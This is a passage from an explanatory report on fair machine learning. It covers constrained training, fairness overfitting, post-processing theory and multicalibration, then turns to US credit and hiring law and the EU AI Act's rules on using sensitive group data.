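*FIFA* (2022), a paper on fair training with imbalanced data, notes that a mixture requires storing every intermediate model to make predictions, which is less feasible with large networks. The alternative is a grid search, which trains one model for each of many penalty settings and keeps the single model with the best balance of accuracy and constraint violation. With two groups, the search covers one number for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it covers three and six numbers, respectively, which Agarwal and colleagues considered too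 computationally demanding. In their tests on four public datasets with logistic regression and boosted decision trees, the reductions method removed most of the disparity, usually with little loss of accuracy.

### Adversaries and boosted trees

Adversarial debiasing replaces the formula for unfairness with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the group attribute from the main model's output or internal features. The main model is rewarded when the adversary predicts wrongly, so training removes information about the group. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so its predictions improve only if the groups differ among people with the same outcome.

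Cherepanova and colleagues trained a face recognition network against an adversary that tried to predict gender from the network's features. A classifier could predict gender from the features with 97% accuracy without the adversary, but only at about chance once the penalty was strong enough. When the training altered men's features, the gap in recognition accuracy between men and women shrank from 4.6 to 1.8 points. This was levelling down, since accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. When the training altered women's features, the gap grew to 8.4 points.

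If the features contain no group information, any decision rule that uses only them accepts both groups at the same rate, which is demographic parity. When the groups have different base rates, no rule better than chance can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. An adversary that sees only the features is therefore unsuitable for enforcing equalized odds.

FairGBM applies the Lagrangian approach to gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It multiplies each constraint violation by a weight and adds the result to the loss used to fit each new tree. It uses a smooth substitute for the error rates when it fits a tree, and the true error rates when it updates the weights. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) applies a similar method to neural networks. On three datasets about income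 and banking, the method lowered the violation early in training, and on one of them it lost little accuracy in doing so.

### Constraints that hold only on the training data

A model can satisfy a constraint on the data it learned from but violate it on new cases. This risk is greatest in large neural networks, which can memorize their training data.

Cherepanova and colleagues trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and added penalties, including one for equalized odds, intended to make it equally accurate for men and women. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of patients and 0.5 for a random one. On the training data, the average gap between the sexes was 0.002 with or without the equalized odds penalty. On the test data, it was 0.047 without the penalty and 0.087 with it, but these two figures are very uncertain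 because the test set had only 234 images. On about 45,000 validation images not used to compute the penalty, the gap was 0.007 in both cases. The penalty probably had no useful effect, but the evidence that it widened the gap is weak.

Cherepanova and colleagues' face recognition results are clearer. One method required the network to separate women's faces from each other more widely during training. On new photographs of people from the training data, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On 1,000 people whom the network had never seen, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points. They also tried applying penalties to data held back from ordinary training, but this did not help, apparently because the network overfitted to that data as well.

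*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) explains part of the failure. A large network can eventually classify every training example correctly. The gap in error rates between groups is then zero on the training data, so the penalty stops having any effect. Demographic parity is an exception, because a perfect classifier still accepts the groups at different rates if their base rates differ.

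MinDiff, a tool in Google's TensorFlow software, penalizes a model during training for differences between groups in the distribution of scores among positives. One study used it to train networks of different sizes to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the group attribute. In a small network, the strongest penalty reduced the gap in false negative rates from 48.8 to 37.1 percentage points. In the largest network, the gap fell only from 42.5 to 41.6 points, while the overall error rose from 5.0% to 5.4%.

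Two remedies kept the penalty active. Early stopping ends training before the network memorizes the data. Flooding reverses the direction of training whenever the ordinary loss falls below a chosen level, so the loss never reaches zero. Veldanda and colleagues then gave each group its own threshold to bring the gap in false negative rates below 10 points, and compared the resulting errors for the largest network:

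| Training method | Error after threshold correction |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.07% |
| MinDiff with early stopping | 4.70% |
| MinDiff with flooding | 4.67% |

MinDiff alone was slightly worse than ordinary training followed by post-processing. Early stopping and flooding can also help a network that has no fairness penalty, so part of the improvement may not come from MinDiff. Early stopping worked much better when it monitored the ordinary loss than when it monitored the loss with the penalty included. On a second dataset, of bird images, flooding helped only a little, and early stopping or weight decay, which keeps parameters small, worked best.

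Even when a model memorizes nothing, a constraint that holds in training can fail on new data because the sample is small. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained networks on the COMPAS data and found that the violation was larger on new data than in training, especially with few examples. Some fairness penalties doubled this difference compared with ordinary training. The limit they derived for demographic parity is smallest when the two groups are the same size. For equalized odds, it depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome, as does the limit for post-processing in the previous section.

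They therefore drew half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples and gender as the group attribute, this balancing reduced the demographic parity gap on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another. Overfitting may not explain the second result, because without balancing, the second penalty's gap hardly changed as the training set grew from 250 to 2,500 examples. Balanced batches may instead have made the penalty more effective.

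Another approach is to limit overfitting by applying the constraint to fewer parameters. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes training the network normally, then retraining only its last layer with the constraint. This is close to post-processing, which fits just a few numbers.

In *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) account for uncertainty about each group's rate in the training objective. For each group, their method computes a range that contains the true rate with high probability. If the ranges for two groups are 0.55 to 0.65 and 0.50 to 0.62, the true gap between them can be at most 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. Training minimizes a combination of this worst-case gap and a similar limit on the error, so the finished model has a guarantee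 on both for new data from the same population.

Any other method requires the same check on fresh data as post-processing does. According to *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026), a gap measured on training data is reliable when the model does not depend too closely on the particular sample and no group is too small.

### Unstable penalties and repeated training

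Even when penalties work, they can be erratic, because networks are usually trained on small batches, and a batch may contain very few people from the relevant group. In the celebrity photographs, 15% of the people are blond and 6% of those are men, so a random batch of 128 images contains about one blond man on average, far too few to estimate an error rate.

The choice of penalty also matters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, sort penalties into those that match predictions across groups, those that match the network's internal features across groups, and those that reduce the statistical dependence between predictions and the group attribute. They found that under several common penalties, a small change in a model's parameters can noticeably change its fairness. Their own penalty compares the whole distribution of predictions in each group and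 discounts differences in scale. On four tabular datasets and one image dataset, it gave a steadier balance between accuracy and fairness as they varied the settings.

The weight λ does not specify the size of the remaining gap, so a developer who needs a gap below 5 points has to train with several weights and measure the gap each time.

### Training once and adjusting later

One way to avoid retraining is to make λ an input to the model. You Only Train Once (YOTO), a general technique that researchers applied to fairness in 2024, trains a single network for many penalty weights. The user then picks a point on the trade-off curve by choosing a weight at decision time. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) reports that the network typically has to be about twice as wide to match models trained separately for each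 weight, so every prediction requires more computation.

Sakata and Fukuchi instead train a model so that post-processing works well on it later. Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, uses a known result about demographic parity. With two groups and the true probability of the outcome for each person, the most accurate rule within a permitted gap accepts people above these thresholds:

Group 1: 1/2 + t / (2p₁)  Group 2: 1/2 − t / (2p₂)

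Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' population shares, and t is a single number that depends on the permitted gap. The second round of the lending example produced thresholds of this form, 0.65 and 0.35, with t = 0.15. Binary search can find t for any permitted gap without changing the model.

Permitting a larger gap moves the thresholds back towards 1/2, and the accuracy the user recovers depends on the people whose decisions change as a result. Sakata and Fukuchi proved that the gain is greater when more people lie close to the thresholds of the strictest rule, which permits no gap. Their method therefore moves people's features towards the boundary set by those thresholds during training. The boundary shifts as the features change, so the program has to solve two linked optimization problems.

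In the paper's experiments on real data, the method gave consistently better trade-offs than ordinary post-processing and was competitive with in-processing methods that need a new model for each setting. But it handles only demographic parity with two groups, its thresholds require the group attribute at decision time, and the developer must control the training.

### More than two possible decisions

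Many systems choose among several options, such as which of five job categories to recommend to a person. Demographic parity then applies to every category separately, and a single threshold per group is no longer enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derived the most accurate rule for this case. For demographic parity, it adjusts the probability of each category i and picks the category with the highest result:

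βᵢ(x) = ηᵢ(x) + Σₐ λᵢₐ × (1 − pₐ(x) / ωₐ)

Here ηᵢ(x) is the probability that category i is correct for a person with features x, pₐ(x) is the probability that that person belongs to group a, and ωₐ is that group's share of the population. The multipliers λᵢₐ are positive where the system assigns category i to members of group a too often and negative where it does so too rarely. The rule estimates group membership from the features, so it does not need the group attribute at decision time.

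Suppose two groups are the same size, and a person has an 80% chance of belonging to group 1. The terms in brackets are then 1 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.6 for group 1 and 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 for group 2. If the system recommends management jobs to group 1 too often, and the multipliers are 0.1 for group 1 and −0.1 for group 2, the adjustment is 0.1 × (−0.6) + (−0.1) × 0.6 = −0.12. This lowers a management job's probability from 0.45 to 0.33, so the system instead recommends a technical job with an unadjusted probability of 0.38.

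When two categories tie, the exact rule may have to choose between them at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore also give a smoother version, which assigns each category a probability that rises with its adjusted value.

The same formula leads to two procedures. The in-processing version extends the reductions method: it alternates between updating the Lagrange multipliers and training a model on the loss they define. The post-processing version estimates ηᵢ(x) and pₐ(x) once, then solves a convex optimization problem to find the multipliers. Both approach the same optimal trade-off curve as the data grow, provided the models are flexible enough to learn the probabilities. With the post-processing version, changing the permitted gap requires only new multipliers. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a parallel pair of procedures for organizations, such as hospitals, that train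 a shared model without pooling their records.

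## When adjusting outputs is enough, and when it fails

The in-processing and post-processing procedures of Zhang, Li and colleagues approach the same trade-off curve, provided the models can learn the true probabilities. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues had proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions based on the Bayes-optimal score, which is the true probability of the outcome given everything known about the case, including the group attribute. If a constraint depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and decision, some rule that uses only this score and the group attribute is as good as any rule that satisfies the constraint, so a developer who had the score would not need to retrain the model to meet it.

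Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal positive predictive value are all constraints of this kind. A requirement that similar applicants receive similar decisions is not one, because it depends on the applicants' features.

### Why the true probability is enough

The proof starts with any rule that satisfies the constraint, however much detail it uses about each applicant. It then uses this rule to build a second one that depends only on the applicant's score and group. For each applicant, the second rule draws the features of a random person with the same group and score, and gives the applicant the decision that the first rule would give that person.

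Suppose that among Group 2 applicants whose true chance of repaying is 40%, the first rule accepts those who have held the same job for five years. If 30% of these applicants have done so, the second rule accepts a random 30%. The Bayes-optimal score already takes job history into account, so these applicants all have the same chance of repaying, whatever their history, and on average both rules accept the same number of repayers and the same number of defaulters. This is true at every score in every group, so the two rules have the same confusion table, and therefore the same loss and constraint violation.

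The random draw is only for the proof. In practice, the developer finds the best derived rule with the group thresholds described earlier.

### How much an imperfect score costs

Nobody has the exact Bayes-optimal score, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the loss from using an approximate one. Let R̂ be the actual score and R* the Bayes-optimal score. The distance between them is

d = max over groups a, outcomes y and thresholds t of |P(R̂ > t | A = a, Y = y) − P(R* > t | A = a, Y = y)|

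In other words, d is the largest difference in any group's true or false positive rate when the same threshold is applied to both scores. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss of the best equalized odds rule derived from R̂ exceeds that of the best equalized odds rule of any kind by at most 2√2 × d. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

The proof uses the ROC plane, where the best fair rule puts both groups at the same point. With the actual score, each group can reach a point within d of it, horizontally and vertically, but the two groups' points may differ. Each group can also reach any point on the straight lines from its own point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). Either both groups can reach one of the two points, or a line from one point crosses a line from the other between them, at a point both groups can reach. The developer uses that common point, and its distance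 from the best rule's point limits the extra loss.

If d is 0.05, the bound allows 14 percentage points of extra error. By the same geometry, the ordinary error rate can rise by at most d, or 5 points, because it is a weighted average of the false positive and false negative rates, and the common point is within d of the best one on each.

A developer cannot calculate d without knowing R*, so neither limit works as a test. But the limits show that a better score makes post-processing safer, and that the score must be good within every combination of group and outcome.

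### An accurate classifier that correction ruins

Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which post-processing fails completely. Half the population has a positive outcome. The group attribute A, coded 0 or 1, matches the outcome 90% of the time, and a feature X matches it 80% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, X and A are unrelated. In a population of 2,000, the numbers are:

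| Group attribute A | Feature X | Positive outcomes | Negative outcomes | True probability of a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 720 | 20 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 180 | 80 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 720 | 0.03 |

The most accurate classifier accepts everyone with A = 1 and rejects everyone with A = 0. Its error is 10%, but its true positive rate is 100% in one group and 0% in the other. A derived predictor uses only the classifier's decision and the group attribute, which are identical here, so it can only choose one acceptance probability for each whole group. Equalized odds requires the two probabilities to be equal, so the corrected rule has an error of 50%, no better than a constant or a coin toss.

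A much better fair rule is to accept everyone with X = 1, which gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, with an error of 20%.

This is consistent with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, because the theorem starts from the score, while the failed correction started from yes-or-no decisions. The last column of the table is the Bayes-optimal score. If the developer sets a threshold of 0.8 for people with A = 1 and 0.2 for people with A = 0, the rule accepts exactly the people with X = 1. Post-processing the score this way recovers the fair rule, which has the lowest error of any equalized odds rule.

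Applying a single threshold of 0.5 removed the information about X from the classifier's output. Scores of 0.97 and 0.69 lead to the same decision, as do 0.31 and 0.03, so the decisions no longer depend on X. This is another reason to ask a vendor for scores.

The training loss matters for the same reason. Woodworth and colleagues showed that a model trained with hinge loss, the loss used in support vector machines, also ends up copying the group attribute. Hinge loss favors predictions that are on the correct side of the boundary by a margin, and its best predictor does not output probabilities. Squared loss and log loss are lowest, on average, when the model outputs the true probability, so they preserve the information that a later correction needs.

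The recovered rule may still be hard to defend to the people it affects. It rejects people with A = 1 whose chance of a positive outcome is 69% and accepts people with A = 0 whose chance is 31%. Any method that reaches equalized odds at 20% error in this population must do the same.

### When the model is too restricted

Squared loss helps only if the model is flexible enough to learn the probabilities. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues kept the same population but allowed a linear model to use only one feature. The lowest squared error comes from using the group attribute, with a score of 0.9 for A = 1 and 0.1 for A = 0. Correction again leaves a constant, because the score contains nothing about X. The squared errors are:

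| Predictor | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Best model with one feature, which uses A | 0.09 |
| Best fair model with one feature, which uses X | 0.16 |
| The model that uses A, after correction | 0.25 |

A limit on the total size of a linear model's weights, which developers often impose to prevent overfitting, can cause the same failure. If the absolute values of the weights can sum to at most 0.3, the model puts all the weight on A. Correcting its outputs gives a squared error of 0.25, while a fair model within the same limit achieves 0.1825.

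The one-feature score is calibrated in both groups because 90% of people with A = 1 have positive outcomes and 10% of people with A = 0 do. Calibration by group is therefore not evidence that a score is suitable for post-processing.

One remedy is to use a less restricted model. An ordinary logistic regression on both features would learn all four probabilities exactly, because X and A are independent given the outcome, so their contributions to the log-odds add. But every developer with limited data has to restrict the model somehow, and it may not be obvious which useful features the restriction has excluded.

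### Constrain loosely, then correct

Woodworth and colleagues concluded that the constraint has to enter the training, but that training alone is not enough either. They proposed a method with two steps, each using half of the data:

1. Train the most accurate model whose constraint violation on the first half stays below a small tolerance.
2. Use the second half to fit a derived predictor to the model's decisions, which removes most of the remaining gap.

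The training constraint rules out a model that copies the group attribute, since such a model would violate it by 100 percentage points. The correction deals with overfitting. Woodworth and colleagues proved that after constrained training alone, the violation on new data can grow with the complexity of the model class. Their limit for corrected rules, described earlier, does not depend on that complexity.

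They also showed that exact correction adds little error when the remaining gap is small. If a classifier is at least as good as chance in each group and has a violation of α, correction raises its error by at most α. This is because correction can give both groups the worse of their two true positive rates and the worse of their two false positive rates, which changes each rate by at most α.

The tolerance should still be as tight as the data allow, which according to the theory means close to the sampling error in the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the population above, suppose the developer permits a gap of 10 points and allows randomized rules. The most accurate rule then has an error of 19%. Correcting its decisions to remove the gap entirely raises the error to about 25.5%, whereas simply using X would have given 20%.

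With enough data, the result is nearly as accurate as the best fair model in the class. However, Woodworth and colleagues proved, under a standard type of assumption in complexity theory, that finding the model in the first step takes exponential time in the worst case, even for linear models. Developers therefore have to approximate that step, for instance with the reductions method or one of the smooth penalties described earlier.

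Woodworth and colleagues also found a weaker constraint for which post-processing costs nothing. They call it equalized correlations, and it requires

cov(R, A) × var(Y) = cov(R, Y) × cov(Y, A)

One constraint allows the score R to be correlated with the group attribute only as far as their correlations with the outcome imply. For linear models trained with squared loss and no limit on their weights, a developer can compute the best constrained model from the best unconstrained one using only means, variances and covariances. If the features, group attribute and outcome are jointly Gaussian, this constraint is the same as equalized odds for linear models. For other data it is generally weaker, so a model that satisfies it may still have unequal error rates.

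### What training can do that correction cannot

*Attainability and Optimality* generalizes the first counterexample. In-processing can choose any rule that correcting yes-or-no decisions could produce, and many others, so the best in-processed rule is at least as accurate as the best corrected one under the same loss and constraint. The paper notes that this result applies to corrections of decisions and is compatible with the optimality of rules derived from the Bayes-optimal score.

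The comparison is between the best rules that exist, but a training run may not find the best one. In experiments in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, in-processing could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not reduce the gap between groups as much as post-processing did. The paper attributes this to the constrained training problem being harder to optimize.

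*Attainability and Optimality* also examines when a model can satisfy equalized odds. A deterministic classifier can do so only if it accepts the same share of positives in every group and the same share of negatives in every group. A rule like "accept if X = 1" meets this condition when X is unrelated to group among people with the same outcome. In most data no feature has this property, so the random decisions described earlier would still be needed even with unlimited data.

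According to the paper's theorem, a developer using randomized rules can always correct an informative classifier into a fair one that is still informative. As worded, the theorem omits the condition that the original classifier must be informative within each group. A classifier that copies the group label A is informative overall, but correcting it for fairness produces a constant.

Equalized odds is even harder to satisfy when a model predicts a quantity, such as income. The paper considers a linear model in which the group attribute influences a feature, which influences the outcome. Unless the noise in both the feature and the outcome is Gaussian, no linear prediction that uses the feature can satisfy equalized odds. A randomized prediction can, under mild conditions, but it may give two identical people different numbers.

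### Scores for constraints chosen later

The counterexamples leave a practical problem. A developer cannot learn the true probability for every case, but calibration within each group is too weak. Multicalibration is a condition in between. It requires a score to be calibrated within many overlapping sets of people at once, such as women, people under 25, and women under 25 with a degree. Let c(x) be 1 for people in a set and 0 for everyone else. A score f is multicalibrated up to an error α if, for every set in the chosen collection,

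Σ over score values v of P(f(x) = v) × |E[(y − v) × c(x) | f(x) = v]| ≤ α

The one-feature score above fails this test. It gives everyone with A = 1 a score of 0.9, but 97% of those with X = 1 have positive outcomes and only 69% of the others do. For the set of people with X = 1, the sum is 0.054. Correcting the score within that set splits 0.9 into 0.97 and 0.69, and 0.1 into 0.31 and 0.03, which are the four probabilities that post-processing needed.

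Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues connected this condition to decision-making in *Omnipredictors* (2021). An omnipredictor is a single score that can serve users with different loss functions, for example users who weigh the two kinds of error differently. Each user takes the action that would be best if the score were the true probability. The results must be nearly as good as those of the best model in a benchmark class, even if that model was trained for that user's loss. The paper proves that a score has this property for a wide family of convex losses if it is multicalibrated with respect to the benchmark models.

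Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues extended the idea to fairness constraints in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022). They proved that post-processing a suitably multicalibrated score gives a rule about as accurate as the best fair model in the benchmark class. The score must be multicalibrated for the groups, for the sets of people that each benchmark model accepts, and for the overlaps between them. If the groups overlap, the score must also be calibrated on the sets that the final thresholds create.

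The adjusted rule is simple even when groups overlap. To equalize false positive rates, it accepts a person if

f(x) > (1 + s) / (2 + s), where s = Σ over groups g of λ_g × (g(x) − β_g)

Here g(x) is 1 if the person belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, β_g is the group's share of all negative cases, and λ_g is a number fitted for each group. The formula applies when 2 + s is positive, which is the usual case. Suppose the groups are women, with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, and people under 25, with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. The thresholds are then:

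| Person | s | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Woman under 25 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| Man under 25 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Woman of 25 or over | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Man of 25 or over | −0.3 | 0.41 |

Ten overlapping groups need ten fitted numbers. A separate threshold for every possible combination of memberships could require 1,024.

Fitting these numbers requires no outcome data. The procedure counts a person with a score of 0.7 as 0.7 of a positive case and 0.3 of a negative one, and uses these fractions to estimate each group's false positive rate. It then raises λ for groups whose rate is too high, lowers it for groups whose rate is too low, and repeats. This is similar to the reductions method, except that each round moves thresholds instead of training a model. Because the procedure assumes the scores are accurate probabilities, the developer still needs labelled cases to test the finished rule.

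The guarantee weakens quickly when multicalibration is imperfect. The rule's error can exceed that of the best fair model by up to 5α + 4√α. An α of 0.0001 allows about 4 extra percentage points, and an α of 0.01 allows 45, which makes the guarantee useless. The constraint also allows larger gaps for small groups, because it multiplies each group's gap by the share of the population who are negative cases in that group. If that share is 2%, a limit of 0.01 permits a gap of 50 percentage points.

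Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the procedure on census data from Pennsylvania with overlapping groups defined by gender and race. With violations limited to 0.01, the largest was 0.0098 and the error was 19.9%. They used ordinary boosted trees with no guarantee of multicalibration, so the experiment shows that the fitting works but does not test the theorem.

### Which scores suit which constraints

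Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022) independently studied a broader range of losses and constraints, including budgets, in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*. Under a budget, the decision about one person depends on everyone else's scores. If a clinic has 100 doses of a vaccine, whether a patient should get one depends on the other patients' risks as well as the patient's own. The user therefore solves the allocation problem for everyone together, treating the scores as true probabilities.

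The developer can train the score without knowing the loss or the constraint, but must know the groups. The conditions the score must meet depend on how complicated the later problem may be. Some problems require only multiaccuracy, which means the average score matches the average outcome in each set of people, but the two need not match at each score value.

| Losses and constraints that may come later | What the score must satisfy within each group |
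|---|---|
| Squared or absolute error, with budgets, demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | Calibration and multiaccuracy |
| Other convex losses and constraints without sudden jumps | Multicalibration |
| Non-convex losses and constraints | Calibration, plus multiaccuracy on the people to whom each benchmark model assigns the same action |

Hu and colleagues assume that the groups do not overlap. If groups overlap, a developer has to divide the population into every combination of them, and the data and computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues avoid this growth, but only for classification error and fairness constraints.

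A fairness constraint alone does not prevent perverse choices within a group, such as the careless lending that demographic parity permits. Hu and colleagues showed that loss functions with a natural ordering property favour rules that accept higher-scoring people first within each group, so the loss can reinforce the protection the constraint is meant to give.

Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, study forecasts made over many rounds, such as daily electricity prices, for users who each have their own goals and constraints. In the simplest version, each user permanently drops any action that has broken one of their constraints and picks the best remaining action according to the forecast. The number of each user's violations therefore never exceeds the number of available actions, however long the process runs. The forecaster needs the list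 of possible goals and constraints in advance, so the method can serve many users at once but can't accommodate a constraint that isn't on the list.

A score can satisfy the omniprediction guarantee and still have an average 25 percentage points away from the true rate, as Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*. Suppose half the population is positive, but the pattern is so complex that no benchmark model does better than chance. A score of 0.5 for everyone is then an omnipredictor, and so is any score that lies between 0.5 and the true outcome (0 or 1) for each person. One such score gives 1 to every positive case and 0.5 to every negative case, so its average is 0.75 when the true rate is 0.5.

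An error like that would be serious for a procedure that estimates false positives from the scores. A developer who expects to add constraints later should therefore ask for evidence of calibration and multiaccuracy rather than rely on a claim of omniprediction. Casacuberta and colleagues also studied a stricter guarantee, loss outcome indistinguishability, which requires the score to perform better or worse than each benchmark model by about the same amount on real outcomes as on outcomes simulated from the score. They proved that, under mild conditions on the loss, this guarantee does require both multiaccuracy and a form of calibration.

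### Training a multicalibrated score

Early multicalibration methods required developers to list every group by hand, and they scaled poorly to large datasets. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The developer names the features that matter, such as age and country, and the method searches for groups within them:

1. Start with the scores of an existing model, and set aside some of the data for validation.
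2. Train boosted decision trees to correct these scores, giving them both the features and the current score as inputs.
3. Rescale the corrected scores slightly, to make up for the caution built into the boosting.
4. Repeat with the new scores as input, and stop when the loss on the validation data no longer falls.
5. Refit on all the data, using the number of rounds found in this way.

The current score has to be an input to the tree because multicalibration concerns errors at particular score values within particular groups. A tree can then isolate, for example, young people in one country with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and correct their scores if they don't match the outcomes. Each correction changes the scores and may create new errors elsewhere, so the method takes several rounds. If the first round makes the validation loss worse, the method keeps the original scores.

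Meta compared the method with Platt scaling, a standard technique that recalibrates all scores with a single curve. In live tests, the new method did significantly better on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, it improved log loss for 88.7% and a standard measure of calibration error for 86.0%. These production figures from Tax and colleagues measure prediction quality and do not show how well the scores support a fairness constraint imposed afterwards.

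Some models may not need post-processing for multicalibration. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* tested models from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters, and found that those with good ordinary calibration tended to be fairly well multicalibrated already. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) likewise found low multicalibration errors in some uncorrected models, though a correction generally lowered them further. A developer can judge whether the correction is worth making by first measuring the error on held-out data for the groups that a future constraint is likely to cover.

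## Whether the group attribute may be used

In lending and hiring, the law may forbid a decision-maker to consider race or sex at all. This often determines the choice of method regardless of accuracy, because group-specific thresholds require knowing each applicant's group at decision time, while most models trained under a constraint do not.

### American law on hiring and credit

American discrimination law recognizes two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than another without adequate justification. Setting a different threshold for each group reduces disparate impact by treating people differently according to their group, so the two parts of the law conflict.

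Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), forbids employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoff scores, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model's score counts as the result of such a test, this provision rules out different thresholds for groups defined by these characteristics, whichever group they would help.

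The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law provides an exception. A statistically sound scoring system may, however, use age as a predictor if age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over, and any system may favor those applicants. A lender can therefore set a lower threshold for older applicants but not for women.

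Lenders may not have the data that in-processing needs. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars them from asking about race or sex, with exceptions for mortgage monitoring, some small-business lending and "self-tests", in which a lender checks its own compliance. But a lender may not evaluate creditworthiness using information that it holds only for a self-test. The regulation does not specify whether training a scoring model on such data would count as evaluating creditworthiness, so a lender would need legal advice before trying it.

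### The retreat from disparate impact

Disparate-impact liability gave companies a legal reason to reduce gaps between groups. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order did not repeal any statute, and the Supreme Court has held that people can bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act.

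The change went further for credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and effective 90 days later, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact claims. The CFPB reasoned that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and does not mention effects. Opponents pointed to congressional reports from the 1970s and to a federal appeals court that had accepted such claims. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. It was unclear whether courts would accept the CFPB's reading, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Mortgage lenders are still subject to the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own disparate-impact laws.

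The rule also makes in-processing a less reliable way to stay within the law. One of the CFPB's stated concerns was that disparate-impact liability might lead lenders to consider prohibited characteristics while developing their policies, as a developer does when training under a fairness constraint. The new commentary to the CFPB's evaluation rules still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. A parity penalty might fit that description, since its purpose is to raise one group's acceptance rate and it works through features that correlate with the group. The regulation does not mention training constraints, and a court could read it either way.

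An older exception, for special purpose credit programs, has also narrowed. These programs let lenders reserve credit for a disadvantaged class of borrowers. Under the 2026 rule, lenders can no longer define that class by race, color, national origin or sex, according to the CFPB's overview page for Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 1002*.

### European rules on sensitive data

The European Union approaches the question through data protection. Article 10(5) of its AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit tools, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on July 8, 2026, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a.

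Article 4a covers deployers as well as providers, and other AI systems as well as high-risk ones. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and six conditions apply:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for instance through pseudonymization.
3. Only authorized people have access, under documented controls.
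4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
6. Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

The EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January to keep the strict-necessity test and a clearly limited scope, the National Law Review reported. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the same package postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. According to the regulation's recitals, providers should be able to correct bias while they prepare for those obligations.

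A bank that buys its scores from a vendor is a deployer, so the extension now gives it a legal basis for using data on ethnicity to measure a gap between groups and fit a post-processing correction. The fourth condition would stop the bank from sending those data to the vendor for retraining.

Applying group thresholds is harder to justify under Article 4a than fitting a rule or training a model. Fitting and training use a fixed set of records, which the organization can delete afterwards, while a threshold rule needs the attribute of every new applicant for as long as it runs. The bank would also struggle to show strict necessity if a model that does not need the attribute at decision time can correct the bias well enough. Article 4a only permits processing the data, and other EU and national law determines whether different thresholds for different ethnic groups are unlawful discrimination.

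### Proxies in a model that cannot see the group

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argued that in-processing's apparent ability to equalize outcomes without unequal treatment is largely an illusion. They studied models that use the group attribute in training but not in decisions, called blind models here. To equalize acceptance rates, a blind model has to favor people whose other features resemble those of the disadvantaged group.

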